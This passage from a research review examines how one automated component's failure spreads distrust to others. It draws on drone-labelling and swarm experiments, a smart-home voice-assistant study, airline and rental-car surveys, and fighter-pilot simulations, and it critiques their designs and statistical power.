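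Reading the feedback also takes longer when there are more components. If an operator opens half of all photographs, this takes 5 seconds for every four labels, one from each drone. If feedback led the operator to open only the faulty drone's photographs, it would halve that time, saving 2.5 seconds. But the operator would also have four messages to read. At one second each, these would take 4 seconds, so the operator would be 1.5 seconds slower overall, although with fewer errors. The operator would save time only by reading each message in less than about 0.6 seconds.

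Messages that appear only after errors would give the operator much less to read. An operator who accepted every label would get an average of 0.3 messages for every four labels, since only the faulty drone makes errors and it makes them 30% of the time. As long as the operator knows that every error triggers a message, they could still learn from the absence of messages that the other drones are reliable. Accuracy rates given in advance require even less reading, because the operator reads them only once. Informed students in the four-drone experiment received both accuracy rates and messages, so designers do not know whether the messages are necessary.

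Operators with more drones have less time to read feedback. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people directed drones in a simulated search for tornado survivors. Each person completed two 12-minute missions with four drones and two with eight. The eight-drone missions had significantly worse outcomes, but they also covered nearly twice the area and had more and larger no-fly zones, so the number of drones was not the only cause. Hartzler and colleagues cite earlier research that put the limit for active control at four drones. The students in the four-drone labelling task did not have to steer, so they probably had more time to read feedback than an operator who also chooses flight paths.

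Hartzler and colleagues also warn that a heavy workload may lead operators to rely on unreliable systems. A detailed display meant to reduce such reliance could therefore increase it, if reading the display leaves operators too busy to open the faulty drone's photographs.

Their experiment raises a further problem for feedback, because the quality of the automation changed over time. The system recommended flight paths, and its recommendations switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants could inspect each path before deciding, reject the whole list unseen, or click "accept" without looking, in which case the system chose a path at random. An average accuracy rate for the mission would have understated the system's accuracy during the good periods and overstated it during the poor ones. A display of recent accuracy would adapt faster, but it would create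 more false impressions because it would be based on fewer cases. The drones in the labelling experiment kept the same accuracy throughout, so the stated rates were as useful as they could be.

Participants in the search task could update a trust rating at any moment. When they reported high trust, they more often behaved accordingly. The students in the labelling experiment gave their ratings after the task, when they had to summarise many separate decisions. Separate ratings for each drone, collected during the task, could show whether trust in the good drones dips just after the faulty one makes an error and then recovers.

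The same feedback may also affect people differently. Alarcon and Capiola describe all-or-none thinking, the belief that one should abandon a machine once it makes an error. An operator who thinks this way may check every photograph from both a drone that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time, because both make mistakes. More precise figures will not help someone who sees machines as either perfect or broken. Practice might help more, if the scenarios show the operator how much time it takes to check a drone that is nearly always right.

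Designers have little research on users to guide these choices. Alarcon and Capiola cite reviews which found that fewer than 1% of studies of explainable AI (methods that show how an AI system reached its output) included people using the systems. They also cite a 2024 study in which novices and computer science students interpreted the same explanations differently. A display that works for students who have just heard how the drones operate may therefore need testing again with the people who will supervise the drones.

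## Making the components look or sound different

Feedback and training help operators keep separate records of components that look the same. Designers could instead make the components look or sound different, so that the records are harder to mix up. A distinctive colour or voice might help an operator remember which component made an error. It might also persuade the operator that the components are separate machines with unrelated faults, though a difference in colour or voice is poor evidence of that.

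### Grouping principles and drones of different shapes

Bean, Rice and Keller applied ideas about perceptual grouping to automation in *The effect of Gestalt psychology on the system-wide trust strategy in automation* (2011). Their participants did a simulated flight task and a second task with the help of components that differed in reliability. According to Lopez and colleagues, participants adopted system-wide trust and performed worse with every component as a result. Trusting the components as a group could worsen performance with both the more and the less reliable ones. But participants might instead have performed badly because they struggled to do two tasks at once, which could also have left them no attention for tracking each component's reliability separately.

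Kluck and colleagues (2018) tried a stronger visual difference in *Stereotypical of Us to Stereotype Them*, a conference paper from the same team as the George Mason drone experiment. Participants identified targets with the help of four drones, which looked similar for half of the participants and differed in colour, wing shape and size for the other half. The idea drew on Gestalt psychology and Donald Campbell's work on when a collection of people looks like a single entity. Lopez and colleagues report that both groups showed system-wide trust, in their trust ratings and in their compliance with the drones' advice.

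This result makes it unlikely that pooling happens only because components look alike. It is weaker evidence that appearance makes no difference at all, because pooling in both groups does not mean equal pooling in both. Suppose one drone is 70% reliable and three are perfect, and that distinct shapes cut the degree of pooling (*w* in the earlier formula) from 0.5 to 0.25:

| | Similar drones (*w* = 0.5) | Different drones (*w* = 0.25) | Change in trust |
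|---|---|---|---|
| Each good drone | 96.3 | 98.1 | +1.9 |
| Faulty drone | 81.3 | 75.6 | −5.6 |

If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experimenter would need about 1,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change for one good drone, and about 200 per group for the faulty drone. An experiment of ordinary size could miss the effect of a remedy that halved the pooling, especially if it examined only the good drones. The changes would be larger if a faulty drone affects the operator's overall opinion more than a good one does.

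Shape and colour might also do little because the operator's decision is about a label, and four drones of different shapes still present the same two labels in the same way. In the earlier George Mason experiment, the label appeared in a panel beside the map, so an operator could answer without looking at the drone. If Kluck and colleagues used a similar display, the differences may have been most visible in the part of the screen that participants had least reason to look at.

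Participants may also have assumed that all four drones ran the same target recognition software. If so, wing shape was irrelevant to whether one drone's errors suggested the others would also make errors. Lopez and colleagues conclude that a remedy may have to make people see the components as fundamentally different, and they tried to do this with voices.

### One voice or four in a smart home

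Lopez and colleagues chose voices because Nass, Steuer and Tauber had found in 1994 that people can tell apart several voices coming from the same device. Lopez's team calls its approach humanness design, a term that covers any feature meant to help a system connect and communicate with its user.

The 82 students who provided complete data used a simulated phone app to set the lights in a bedroom, living room, kitchen and dining room. In each trial, they received a random brightness level for each room. They could move a slider themselves or delegate the room to a voice assistant. In the one-voice group, one assistant controlled all four rooms. In the four-voice group, each room had its own assistant, with its own name and synthetic female voice.

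At the end of each trial, the assistant reported whether it had adjusted the lights correctly in each room that the student had delegated. For rooms they set by hand, students got only a text message. The automation worked perfectly in all four rooms for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, its reliability fell to 60% in the living room and stayed at 100% in the others. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each block.

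The table shows the averages before and after the living room became unreliable. Use is the share of trials in which students delegated the room.

| Room | Trust, one voice | Trust, four voices | Use, one voice | Use, four voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 | 35% → 28% | 35% → 22% |
| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 | 35% → 51% | 38% → 35% |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 | 34% → 52% | 36% → 35% |
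| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 | 34% → 50% | 35% → 34% |

Both groups lost trust in the living room. Trust in each of the other rooms rose significantly in the one-voice group but did not change significantly in the four-voice group. Lopez and colleagues conclude that one voice led people to judge the system as a whole, while four voices led them to judge each room separately.

### Why a rise in trust is hard to interpret

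Trust in the good rooms went up in the one-voice result, so this is not a pull-down effect. The rise counts as system-wide trust only in the broad sense that one component's failures changed trust in the others, and only if the living room's failures caused it. They could have, by making the other three rooms look better in contrast. But the students may also have been learning, rather late, that those rooms always worked.

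Lopez and colleagues accept that late calibration has some merit as an explanation. They reply that trust in the good rooms changed while those rooms' reliability stayed the same and the living room's fell, which they call a strong sign of system-wide trust. But late calibration would also produce this change, because someone who starts with too little trust in a perfect component should trust it more after seeing it work, even though its reliability has not changed.

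The students still had much to learn, since their average trust in the perfect rooms was only about 45 after the first block. They had delegated each room in about 35% of the 12 trials, so the average student had heard the automation succeed only about four times per room.

The ratings also varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of about 35 points. Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, so many students must have given ratings near the ends of the scale. The question was how far they had trusted the automation "in this scenario", so a student who had set every light by hand might reasonably have answered zero without thinking the automation inaccurate.

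To measure how the faulty living room affected trust, an experimenter would need a group whose four rooms all worked for the full 60 trials. Lopez and colleagues suggest a future study of this kind. The table shows how much the interpretation depends on that group's result, assuming that trust without a fault would have ended at the same level with one voice as with four.

| Average trust in the three good rooms if nothing had failed | Effect of the fault with one voice (actual trust 65) | Effect of the fault with four voices (actual trust 42) |
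|---|---|---|
| 45 | Raised trust by 20 points | Lowered trust by 3 points |
| 65 | No effect | Lowered trust by 23 points |
| 85 | Lowered trust by 20 points | Lowered trust by 43 points |

The published interpretation holds only if something close to the top row is true, in which 48 more trials of perfect performance would have left trust unchanged. In the middle row, the interpretation is reversed, so the one-voice group would have judged each room on its own record, while the four-voice group would have shown a large pull-down effect that looked like stable trust. The middle row is plausible because Schuler and Yang found that people came to depend more on a single imperfect aid as they gained experience with it.

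Late calibration does not by itself explain why only the one-voice group learned. One possibility is that a single voice builds up a record faster. In the first block, the one assistant reported about 17 successes to the average student, while each of the four assistants reported only about four. But if this mattered much, the one-voice group should already have been more trusting after that block, yet the two groups' ratings were almost identical.

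The contrast explanation has a similar problem. The four-voice group could compare a failing living room with three working rooms just as easily, yet its trust in those rooms did not rise. Contrast would have to operate mainly between one assistant's jobs rather than between assistants. A student might think, for example, "this assistant is bad at the living room but good at everything else". That is possible, but it would mean the one-voice group distinguished sharply between the rooms, and it would be odd to call that system-wide trust.

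### Which group had the better judgement

Making components distinct is meant to help people match their trust to each component's reliability. The one-voice group did this better. The good rooms were 40 percentage points more reliable than the faulty one, and by the end the one-voice group trusted them 44 points more, compared with 18 points more in the four-voice group.

Trust ratings and reliability are measured in different units, so the close match between 44 and 40 may be a coincidence. But however the scale is interpreted, a rating of 42 for lights that have never failed is hard to call good calibration. Using four voices may have stopped trust in one room from affecting trust in another, but left people too distrustful of the three rooms where the lights never failed. A designer would choose the four voices based on spillover alone, but the single voice based on the final ratings.

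### What the students did

Lopez and colleagues report that the number of voices did not affect how people used the automation. With both groups combined, use of the living room's automation fell and use of the automation in the three good rooms rose. In the group averages, though, the rise came entirely from the one-voice group, whose use of the good rooms' automation went from about 34% of trials to 51%. The four-voice group's use went from about 36% to 35%.

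The conclusion rests on a test of whether the *differences between rooms* changed by different amounts in the two groups, and the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.295). This test would not detect one group starting to delegate every room more often, and the paper does not test that overall change separately. The gap between the groups in the second block, 51% against 35%, is roughly twice its standard error. It could be chance, but it is too large to treat as evidence that the groups behaved alike.

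This also weakens Lopez and colleagues' argument that, because use was similar, different amounts of experience with the automation cannot explain the groups' different trust ratings. Students heard an assistant report on a room only when they had delegated that room. At the average rates of use, the one-voice group heard about 73 success reports from the good rooms in the second block, and the four-voice group heard about 50. The extra successes may have raised trust, or higher trust may have led to more delegation. Either way, trust ratings and behaviour moved together more closely than the published summary suggests.

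The experiment could not show whether students checked the right rooms. The closest measure of checking was manual override, in which a student delegated a room and then also adjusted it by hand. Students did this in only 9% of trials in the first block and 6% in the second, too rarely for a useful analysis.

The students also had little need of the automation. Their average confidence that they could do the task without it was above 90 out of 100 in both blocks, well above their trust in any room. If people delegate only when they trust the automation more than themselves, many of these students would have kept using the sliders however the assistants sounded. Four voices might affect behaviour more clearly in a task that is hard to do by hand.

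### Human partners and different robots

Lopez and colleagues cite Ross's simulated building search as a precedent for the rise in trust. In that study, people sometimes trusted a reliable partner more when it worked beside an unreliable one. The precedent is weak for a smart home, because the direction of the bias depended on what participants believed the agents were.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that trust may rise with humanlike machines where it falls with plain ones. This would fit the difference between humans and robots in Ross's experiment, but it does not explain why trust rose with one humanlike voice and not with four. If humanness caused the rise, four named assistants should have raised trust at least as much as one did.

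Some of Ross's participants worked with two equally reliable agents, a baseline that the smart-home study lacked. Ross's comparison of similar and different robots, described earlier, gave no clear evidence that differences between machines keep distrust from spreading.

### Differences that carry information

Changes to appearance and voice are attractive because they are easy to make. Lopez and colleagues point out that a company could add more assistants to an existing smart home without altering the software that controls the lights. They expect stronger humanlike features, such as a visible body or the ability to adapt to the user, to have larger effects.

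The same advantage means these changes can mislead users. If four assistants are only four voices for one lighting controller, a fault in the living room may be an early sign of trouble in the kitchen. Users who believe the assistants are independent would ignore that warning.

A display could instead show operators which components' errors might share a cause. For example, drones running one version of the recognition software could be blue and those running another version green. An operator who saw one blue drone fail would then have reason to check the other blue drones and leave the green ones alone. The differences between the drones in Kluck and colleagues' study gave participants no such guidance, so the result does not rule out a benefit from colours that do.

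## Surveys about described failures

Operators can limit their distrust to the right components if they know which ones share a cause of failure. Airline passengers rarely know how an aircraft's devices are connected, and several surveys have tested how far passengers' distrust spreads when one device fails. The devices in these surveys look nothing alike and do different jobs, and respondents are only told about the failure in a story.

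Winter, Rice and Reid recruited 98 people from European countries online for the 2014 oxygen-mask survey described earlier. One group read about a four-hour flight on which an alarm sounds and the masks drop. The pilot explains that the automation that operates the masks failed and that there is no emergency. A control group read about the same flight without the incident. Both groups then rated their trust in the automation that operates the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens, from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

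Rice and colleagues gave the same story to 94 people in the United States. They then wrote a second story and gave it to 120 others. In it, the low-fuel light of a rental car comes on, and the driver stops and finds the tank almost full. This group rated the fuel light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

### How far distrust spread between devices

In all three surveys, people who read about a failure gave lower average ratings than the control group. The last column of the table is calculated from the published test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.

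| Survey | Described failure | Partial eta squared | Fall in average trust across the five devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, Rice and Reid, Europe | Oxygen masks | 0.09 | 0.6 standard deviations |
| Rice and colleagues, United States | Oxygen masks | 0.37 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| Rice and colleagues, United States | Low-fuel light | 0.33 | 1.4 standard deviations |

These averages include the device that failed, so they are a poor measure of how far distrust spread. If trust in the masks fell by four points and trust in the other four devices did not change, the average would still fall by 0.8 points. Neither paper tests the four working devices separately.

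A better clue is whether trust fell equally in all five devices. Winter, Rice and Reid report that, among the Europeans, trust in most of the other devices fell almost as much as trust in the masks, and the differences between devices were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.066). In both American surveys, the size of the fall varied a great deal between devices, presumably because trust fell furthest in the one that had failed. So although the Americans lost more trust overall, their distrust was probably more component-specific.

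### Why lower ratings may be reasonable

Participants in the gauge experiments could see that a perfect aid was right repeatedly, whereas survey respondents know only that the landing gear belongs to an aircraft whose oxygen masks have just failed. Rice and colleagues stress that distrust spread even though people had no information about the other devices' reliability. But that lack of information makes the lower ratings easier to defend, because respondents who suspect poor maintenance have no good record to weigh against that suspicion. It also means that there is no correct rating to compare theirs with, so the surveys cannot measure calibration.

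A lower rating does not necessarily mean distrust either. Someone whose rating drops from +2 to +1 still trusts the landing gear and might board the next flight without hesitation.

Respondents also had no decisions to make and nothing to check. Rice and colleagues accept that what people say may differ from what they do, but they expect no major difference here because the original evidence for system-wide trust came from behaviour. However, that evidence came from people using the aids themselves, so it does not show what behaviour a passenger's rating would predict. Rice and colleagues call for tests with pilots, who could leave a reliable system switched off in an emergency because another one had failed.

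All the described device failures were false alarms. A story about a miss would be hard to compare with them, because a fuel light that stays off while the tank runs dry has much worse consequences than one that comes on for no reason.

### From machines to people, and from people to machines

Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust* (2016), asked whether distrust of a machine extends to the people around it. Their 392 respondents, half from the United States and half from India, read either the oxygen-mask story or the control story. They rated the same five devices, as well as the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive.

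Trust fell in both the devices and the people. When Mehta and Rice repeated the analysis without the masks, the failure still had a partial eta squared of 0.18, equivalent to a fall in trust of about 0.9 standard deviations. This check makes their evidence that distrust spreads stronger than that of the earlier surveys. They suggest that passengers see the whole airline as one system and hold the chief executive responsible for its safety culture.

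That is a sensible view for a passenger. The maintenance manager is an even clearer case, because the job includes maintaining equipment such as the masks. Calling all five people unrelated to the failure therefore makes the spread look less rational than it is.

Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019) reversed the scenario in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?* ("SWT" stands for system-wide trust), so that a person made the error. The aircraft unexpectedly starts to descend, and the pilot admits having made an error and promises to correct it. Respondents' trust fell in the rest of the staff and in the automation. The 400 respondents again came from the United States and India.

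The table uses the published correlations to compare the two surveys. It shows how much lower trust was after each failure, in standard deviations. It leaves out the masks in the first survey and the pilot in the second, and again assumes groups of equal size.

| Described failure | Country | Fall in trust in automation | Fall in trust in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen masks | United States | 1.23 | 0.98 |
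| Oxygen masks | India | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Pilot's error | United States | 1.08 | 1.32 |
| Pilot's error | India | 0.54 | 0.76 |

When a machine or a person failed, distrust spread somewhat further to others of the same kind. But most of it carried over between machines and people, so similarity can explain only a small part of the spread.

Mehta and colleagues consider their most important finding to be that a pilot's error did not raise trust in automation. They infer that passengers are not ready for aircraft without pilots. This goes further than the evidence, because the survey did not ask about such aircraft. A passenger might also reasonably wonder why the autopilot, which normally holds an aircraft's altitude, allowed the descent.

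In both surveys, the failure changed the Americans' ratings more than the Indians'. Mehta and Rice attribute this to culture, arguing that people in collectivist societies learn to trust without question. If that were the whole explanation, the Indian respondents should also have given higher ratings than the Americans when nothing went wrong, but they gave lower ones. The Americans may have been more willing to use the ends of the scale.

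Winter, Rice and colleagues (2015), in *Consumer Trust Ratings After an Airline Accident*, found that an accident at one airline lowered trust in all airlines. Poor maintenance at that airline cannot explain the loss of trust in the others, but shared aircraft models, suppliers or regulators might.

### Similarity and functional relatedness

None of these surveys asked people how similar they thought the components were, or how closely related in function. Their answers could help separate two explanations that the average ratings can't distinguish. If people generalise by similarity, a failure of the oxygen masks should lower trust in other machines more than in any person. If they generalise by function, it should lower trust in the maintenance manager more than in the video screens.

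Ratings of relatedness would also help to show whether people are making a mistake. If someone wrongly believes that the masks and the flaps share a computer, it is reasonable for them to distrust the flaps. That distrust is less consistent with calling the two devices unrelated, unless the person suspects a broader problem, such as careless maintenance.

*Trust in systems* (Atchley, Barr and colleagues, 2024) reviewed inconsistencies in research on trust, a field that includes these contagion effects, and listed 17 unanswered questions. The surveys' results are also inconsistent, since distrust spread almost evenly across devices in Europe but much less evenly in the United States. The surveys also come from one circle of researchers. Rice is an author of every transport survey described here and of a larger one with about 780 people, *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About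 Trust in Transportation Automation* (Winter, Rice and colleagues), which looked for differences between cultures.

### Negative feelings as a predictor

Rice and colleagues also looked at which people lose the most trust. In the flight survey, they tried 12 possible predictors, including age, gender, income, education, experience with automation and fear of flying. The only useful one was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail. It accounted for 16% of the variance in loss of trust for the masks and 21% for the other four devices. In the rental-car survey, the figures were 15% for the fuel light and 18% for the other devices.

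The same predictor emerged from two separate samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though one of 12 predictors will often look important by chance in a single sample.

The way Rice and colleagues calculated loss of trust is a bigger problem. Participants had not rated the devices before reading about the failure, so Rice and colleagues subtracted each person's rating from the control group's average. If that average is 2, someone who would have rated the landing gear at 0 anyway counts as having lost two points of trust, even though the story did not change their rating. People who dislike automation failures may trust automation less in general. If so, this dislike should also predict low ratings in the control group, but the paper does not test that.

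Because they found no other predictors, Rice and colleagues conclude that system-wide trust affects people regardless of their personal characteristics. Their samples were too small to support this. Only 49 people in the flight survey read about a failure. With that many people, an analysis has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is at least about 0.39, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect of age or education.

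The surveys in the United States and India measured emotion more directly, with questions about how the story made people feel. In Mehta and Rice's survey, the oxygen-mask failure lowered the average answer from 1.16 to −1.30 among Americans and from 1.03 to −0.51 among Indians.

Mehta and Rice then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between the failure and trust remains when feelings are held constant. For Americans' trust in the four working devices, the link shrank from −0.52 to −0.13 on a scale where 0 means no link. The two surveys contain eight such analyses, one for each combination of survey, country and type of component. Across the eight, feelings accounted for between about half of the link and all of it.

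Mehta and Rice take this to mean that people based their trust on emotion, but the figures fit equally well if people reasoned first and the feelings followed. A passenger who concludes that the airline is careless will trust the landing gear less and feel worse about the flight. Holding feelings constant would then remove much of the link, even though the feelings came after the reasoning.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by changing people's feelings without giving them reason to doubt the equipment. For example, one group could read about a flight on which severe turbulence frightens everyone but every device works. If trust in the flaps fell as much as it does after the mask failure, emotion would be the better explanation.

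Average trust fell by about as much in the rental-car survey as in the American flight survey, although a needless fuel warning is much less frightening than oxygen masks falling from the ceiling. Fear therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, but this is weak evidence because people rated different devices and the averages include the device that failed.

### From one AI system to AI in general

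Researchers have also used surveys to test whether people judge AI systems as a group. Much of the evidence comes from the 13 studies mentioned earlier, reported in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which had 3,724 participants in total. The researchers described a failure by an algorithm or a human employee in government services, sometimes using real news articles, and then measured how far participants expected a *different* algorithm or employee to fail too.

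Longoni and colleagues argue that people generalised more about algorithms than about employees because they see algorithms as an out-group, a group they do not belong to, and tend to think members of such groups are all alike. They asked 300 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves. Algorithms averaged 1.86 and humans 5.34. This difference is unsurprising and does not show that group membership causes the generalising.

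Their evidence about perceived similarity is more relevant. In one study, they tested whether beliefs about how alike each group's members are could explain the effect, alongside other explanations such as knowledge of AI. In another, they emphasised the differences between members to see whether the effect disappeared. They report that both kinds of test support their explanation.

People who believe that algorithms vary less than employees do are right to learn more from one algorithm's failure than from one employee's, so any mistake lies in the belief itself. Longoni and colleagues consider the belief mistaken for government algorithms, because agencies either build their own systems or buy them from various suppliers. The public is unlikely to know this, so an agency could perhaps limit the damage from another agency's failure by explaining who built its own system. That explanation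 would not help an operator whose four drones all run the same software.

Longoni and colleagues also found that the spread of distrust could make people less inclined to apply for public services. They measured this because citizens usually cannot choose whether a person or an algorithm handles their claim, but can decide whether to make one. An intention to apply is closer to behaviour than a trust rating, but it is still self-reported.

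Manoli and colleagues found that the comparison between AI and humans depends on how broadly the group is defined. In their first experiment, 720 people read the office-assistant story described earlier, but the assistant was unnamed and was either a chatbot or a human. Respondents then judged how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to act morally and immorally, and how much moral concern they deserved.

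One assistant's wrongdoing worsened people's opinions of other assistants of the same kind, about equally for chatbots and humans. The double standard described earlier appeared only in the second experiment, which gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs or all humans. People did not extend one human assistant's misconduct to humans in general.

In the second experiment, people judged the AI that did wrong less harshly than the human who did the same, but only the AI's wrongdoing affected opinions of its whole group. A stronger reaction to the individual AI therefore cannot explain why the effect spread to the group. Similarly, an operator might judge one drone leniently for an error and still become warier of the entire fleet.

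Experiments in which people use several algorithms are closer to the operator's situation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that earlier studies of spillover typically involved separate systems or hypothetical scenarios. It also describes research in which people used several algorithms for prediction tasks, and poor performance by one made them less willing to use other, unrelated ones. The researchers called this a "one bad apple" effect and attributed it to reduced confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. If that is right, a failure may lower people's expectations of working with AI in general, even when they have no particular complaint about the next system.

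## Pilots, swarms and AI agents

The pull-down effect, in which one system's failure lowers trust in the others, has appeared mostly among students and survey respondents with little or no experience of the systems they judged. Experienced fighter pilots showed no significant pull-down effect in a 2024 simulator study, *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* by Joseph Lyons, Janine Mator and colleagues. Lyons, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, wanted to test the effect with real operators because earlier researchers had studied it only in laboratories.

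### Thirteen pilots with four drones each

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports on 13 active and retired pilots who had flown fighters such as the F-16 and F-35. In an immersive cockpit simulator, each pilot completed six missions with four drones, watching the drones for errors and finally choosing one to strike a ground target.

All four drones worked in two of the missions. In the other four missions, one drone fell behind the formation and then corrected itself, according to slides that Mator and Piper presented while the study was under way. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error. If they did not, an air battle manager told them about it over the headset.

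The six missions gave each pilot 24 drones to judge:

| Drone | Number per pilot |
|---|---|
| Failed during the mission | 4 |
| Worked, but flew beside one that failed | 12 |
| Worked, in a mission without failures | 8 |

With a pull-down effect, pilots would trust the 12 working drones that flew beside a failed one less than the 8 from missions without failures. Dolan reports that a faulty drone did not significantly lower trust in the working ones, and that pilots could tell faulty drones from working ones.

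Pilots also found the faulty drones more mentally demanding and reported less workload with drones they trusted more. Dolan suggests that trust might reduce workload. But the failure could explain both ratings, since pilots trust a drone less and have to watch it more when it falls out of formation.

### What 13 pilots can and cannot show

With 13 people, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is at least about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. A moderate pull-down effect could therefore have gone undetected. Recruiting the planned 16 pilots would have helped only slightly. Opposite biases like those in Chung and Yang's study, which Purdue University summarises, could also have cancelled each other out.

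A larger sample would not solve another problem, which is that the same pilots flew both kinds of mission. Suppose a pilot rates every drone 6 out of 7 until the first failure, and from then on rates working drones only 5 for the rest of the session. If the missions came in random order, a mission without failures would come before all four missions with failures only one time in five. Working drones in missions without failures would then average

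0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2

Working drones beside a failed one would have an average trust rating of 5. The true loss of trust would be a full point, but the comparison would show a loss of only 0.2. The study is therefore much better at ruling out distrust that lasts for one mission than distrust that persists. Giving a separate group of pilots only perfect drones would avoid this problem.

### Why pilots may differ from students

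Dolan attributes the result to the pilots' expertise. This is plausible, but no students flew the same missions, so the task could also be the cause.

Telling people which drone has failed is unlikely to be enough on its own to preserve their trust in the others. Informed students in the four-drone labelling experiment also knew which drone was faulty, yet they trusted the other drones less.

The type of failure may matter more. A student had to open the photograph to check a drone's label, whereas a pilot could presumably see that the other three drones were holding formation. The pilot therefore had less reason to judge them by the one that lagged. The lag was also brief and the drone corrected it without help, while the students' faulty drone kept making errors.

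Pilots may also have treated a lag as a minor, familiar error. The researchers asked them to rate each error's severity, to check whether trust in the other drones fell more after errors that pilots considered serious. A lag is weak evidence of whether a drone can hit a target, and pilots might have reacted differently if a drone had attacked the wrong vehicle.

### The choice of a drone for the strike

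The researchers used each pilot's choice of drone for the strike as a behavioural measure of trust. Dolan gives no figures for these choices. The choices can show whether pilots avoided the drone that had failed, but they are a poor test of whether distrust spread, because a pilot who has lost trust in all four drones equally must still choose one. If pilots could have cancelled the strike or carried it out themselves, any general loss of trust would have shown in their behaviour.

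The choice could reveal distrust of one type of drone. The researchers called some drones SNAKE and others LION and suggested that the two types had different capabilities. Some missions used a single type and others used two drones of each. If a SNAKE failed in a mixed group, pilots who avoided only that drone and had no other preference should pick the remaining SNAKE a third of the time, since two LIONs were also left. If they picked it much less often, their distrust would have spread from the failed SNAKE to the other one.

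Giving the drones different names and capabilities had no significant effect, and neither did the different shapes and colours described earlier. Lyons was surprised, and told Dolan that the scenario may not have given pilots enough need for two types of drone. If every drone can do the strike equally well, pilots have little reason to consider its type. The study also found no measurable pull-down effect that different types could have reduced, so it could not show whether such differences would help operators who do let distrust spread.

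Lyons called for replication with other groups and in other settings. The result is the best evidence so far that trained operators can limit their distrust to the drone that made an error. But the error was mild and visible, and the result does not show that pilots always do so.

### Why a swarm is not four separate drones

The drones in these experiments erred independently of one another, unlike the members of a swarm. Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, describe swarms as tens or even hundreds of robots that follow local rules, each adjusting its behaviour to that of its nearest neighbours. No robot needs a plan of the whole task, and the group can usually carry on after losing some members.

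The same rules can spread an error. *Trust-Aware Behavior Reflection for Robot Swarm Self-Healing* describes how wrong information from faulty robots can split a swarm or send it in the wrong direction.

In a simplified example of how one faulty drone can mislead a swarm, three healthy drones fly straight ahead, at 0°, and a fourth is stuck at 40°. At each step, every healthy drone adopts the average heading of all four. Their heading becomes 10° after the first step, then 17.5°, about 23° and about 27°. With nothing else to guide them, they will converge on 40°. If they left the faulty drone out of the average, they would stay at 0°.

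An operator who distrusts the whole group here is right to do so, because the healthy members now fly the wrong way too.

*Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020) describes an experiment in which one failed drone pulled a simulated swarm off its expected path. A method called Trust-R limited the failed drone's influence and kept the swarm on course. Participants reported faults significantly more often with the traditional control method than with Trust-R. When the fault was left uncorrected, 41% of participants correctly identified the failed drone from abnormal cooperation with its neighbours, and 17% identified a failed drone from its own motion. An operator who watched each drone in isolation might therefore have missed the more useful clue.

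A robot that shuts down does less harm to a swarm than one that keeps sending its neighbours wrong information. Losing 13 of 256 robots makes the swarm about 5% smaller, but a single robot that keeps sending a wrong heading may divert many others. How far trust in the swarm should fall therefore depends on what the failed robots do as well as how many there are.

### Experiments with degraded swarms

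Capiola and colleagues first studied this question in 2020, using recordings of swarms searching for targets. Participants were more willing to rely on a swarm in a future search when 5% or 15% of its members had degraded than when 20% or 50% had. Hamdan and colleagues point out that these participants only watched, and that they lost nothing if a swarm did badly.

Hamdan's team therefore gave people some control and a financial stake. Each of 23 participants supervised a simulated swarm of 256 robots in six three-minute searches and earned 10 cents for every target the swarm found, on top of a fixed payment. One minute into each search, between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded. Participants could then change the swarm's direction once. The researchers interpreted a longer wait before intervening as a sign of trust.

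| Share of robots degraded | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.41 | 3.12 | 3.09 |
| Intention to rely on the swarm, from 1 to 5 | 3.60 | 3.39 | 3.13 | 3.37 | 3.05 | 3.22 |
| Average wait, in seconds | 33 | 19 | 25 | 26 | 29 | 14 |

The averages mostly fell as more robots degraded, but none of the three trends was statistically significant. The COVID-19 pandemic had stopped recruitment early. The researchers calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if degradation explained at least 5% of the variance. The estimates were 3% to 4%, so the result does not contradict the 2020 finding.

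Participants' reported trust was also almost unrelated to how long they waited before intervening. The wait correlated at −0.01 with trustworthiness ratings and −0.10 with intentions to rely on the swarm. It may be a poor measure of trust. Someone might redirect the swarm at once because they doubt it, or because they have spotted a better area to search and trust the swarm to go there.

Giving people control also made their ratings harder to interpret. Once a participant had redirected a swarm, its search differed from everyone else's, so a rating might reflect the route or the number of targets found instead of the degradation. The recordings had avoided these differences, but they did not separate degradation from performance either. In one of the group's earlier studies, people were least willing to rely on the swarms with the most degraded members, even though those swarms had found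 the most targets.

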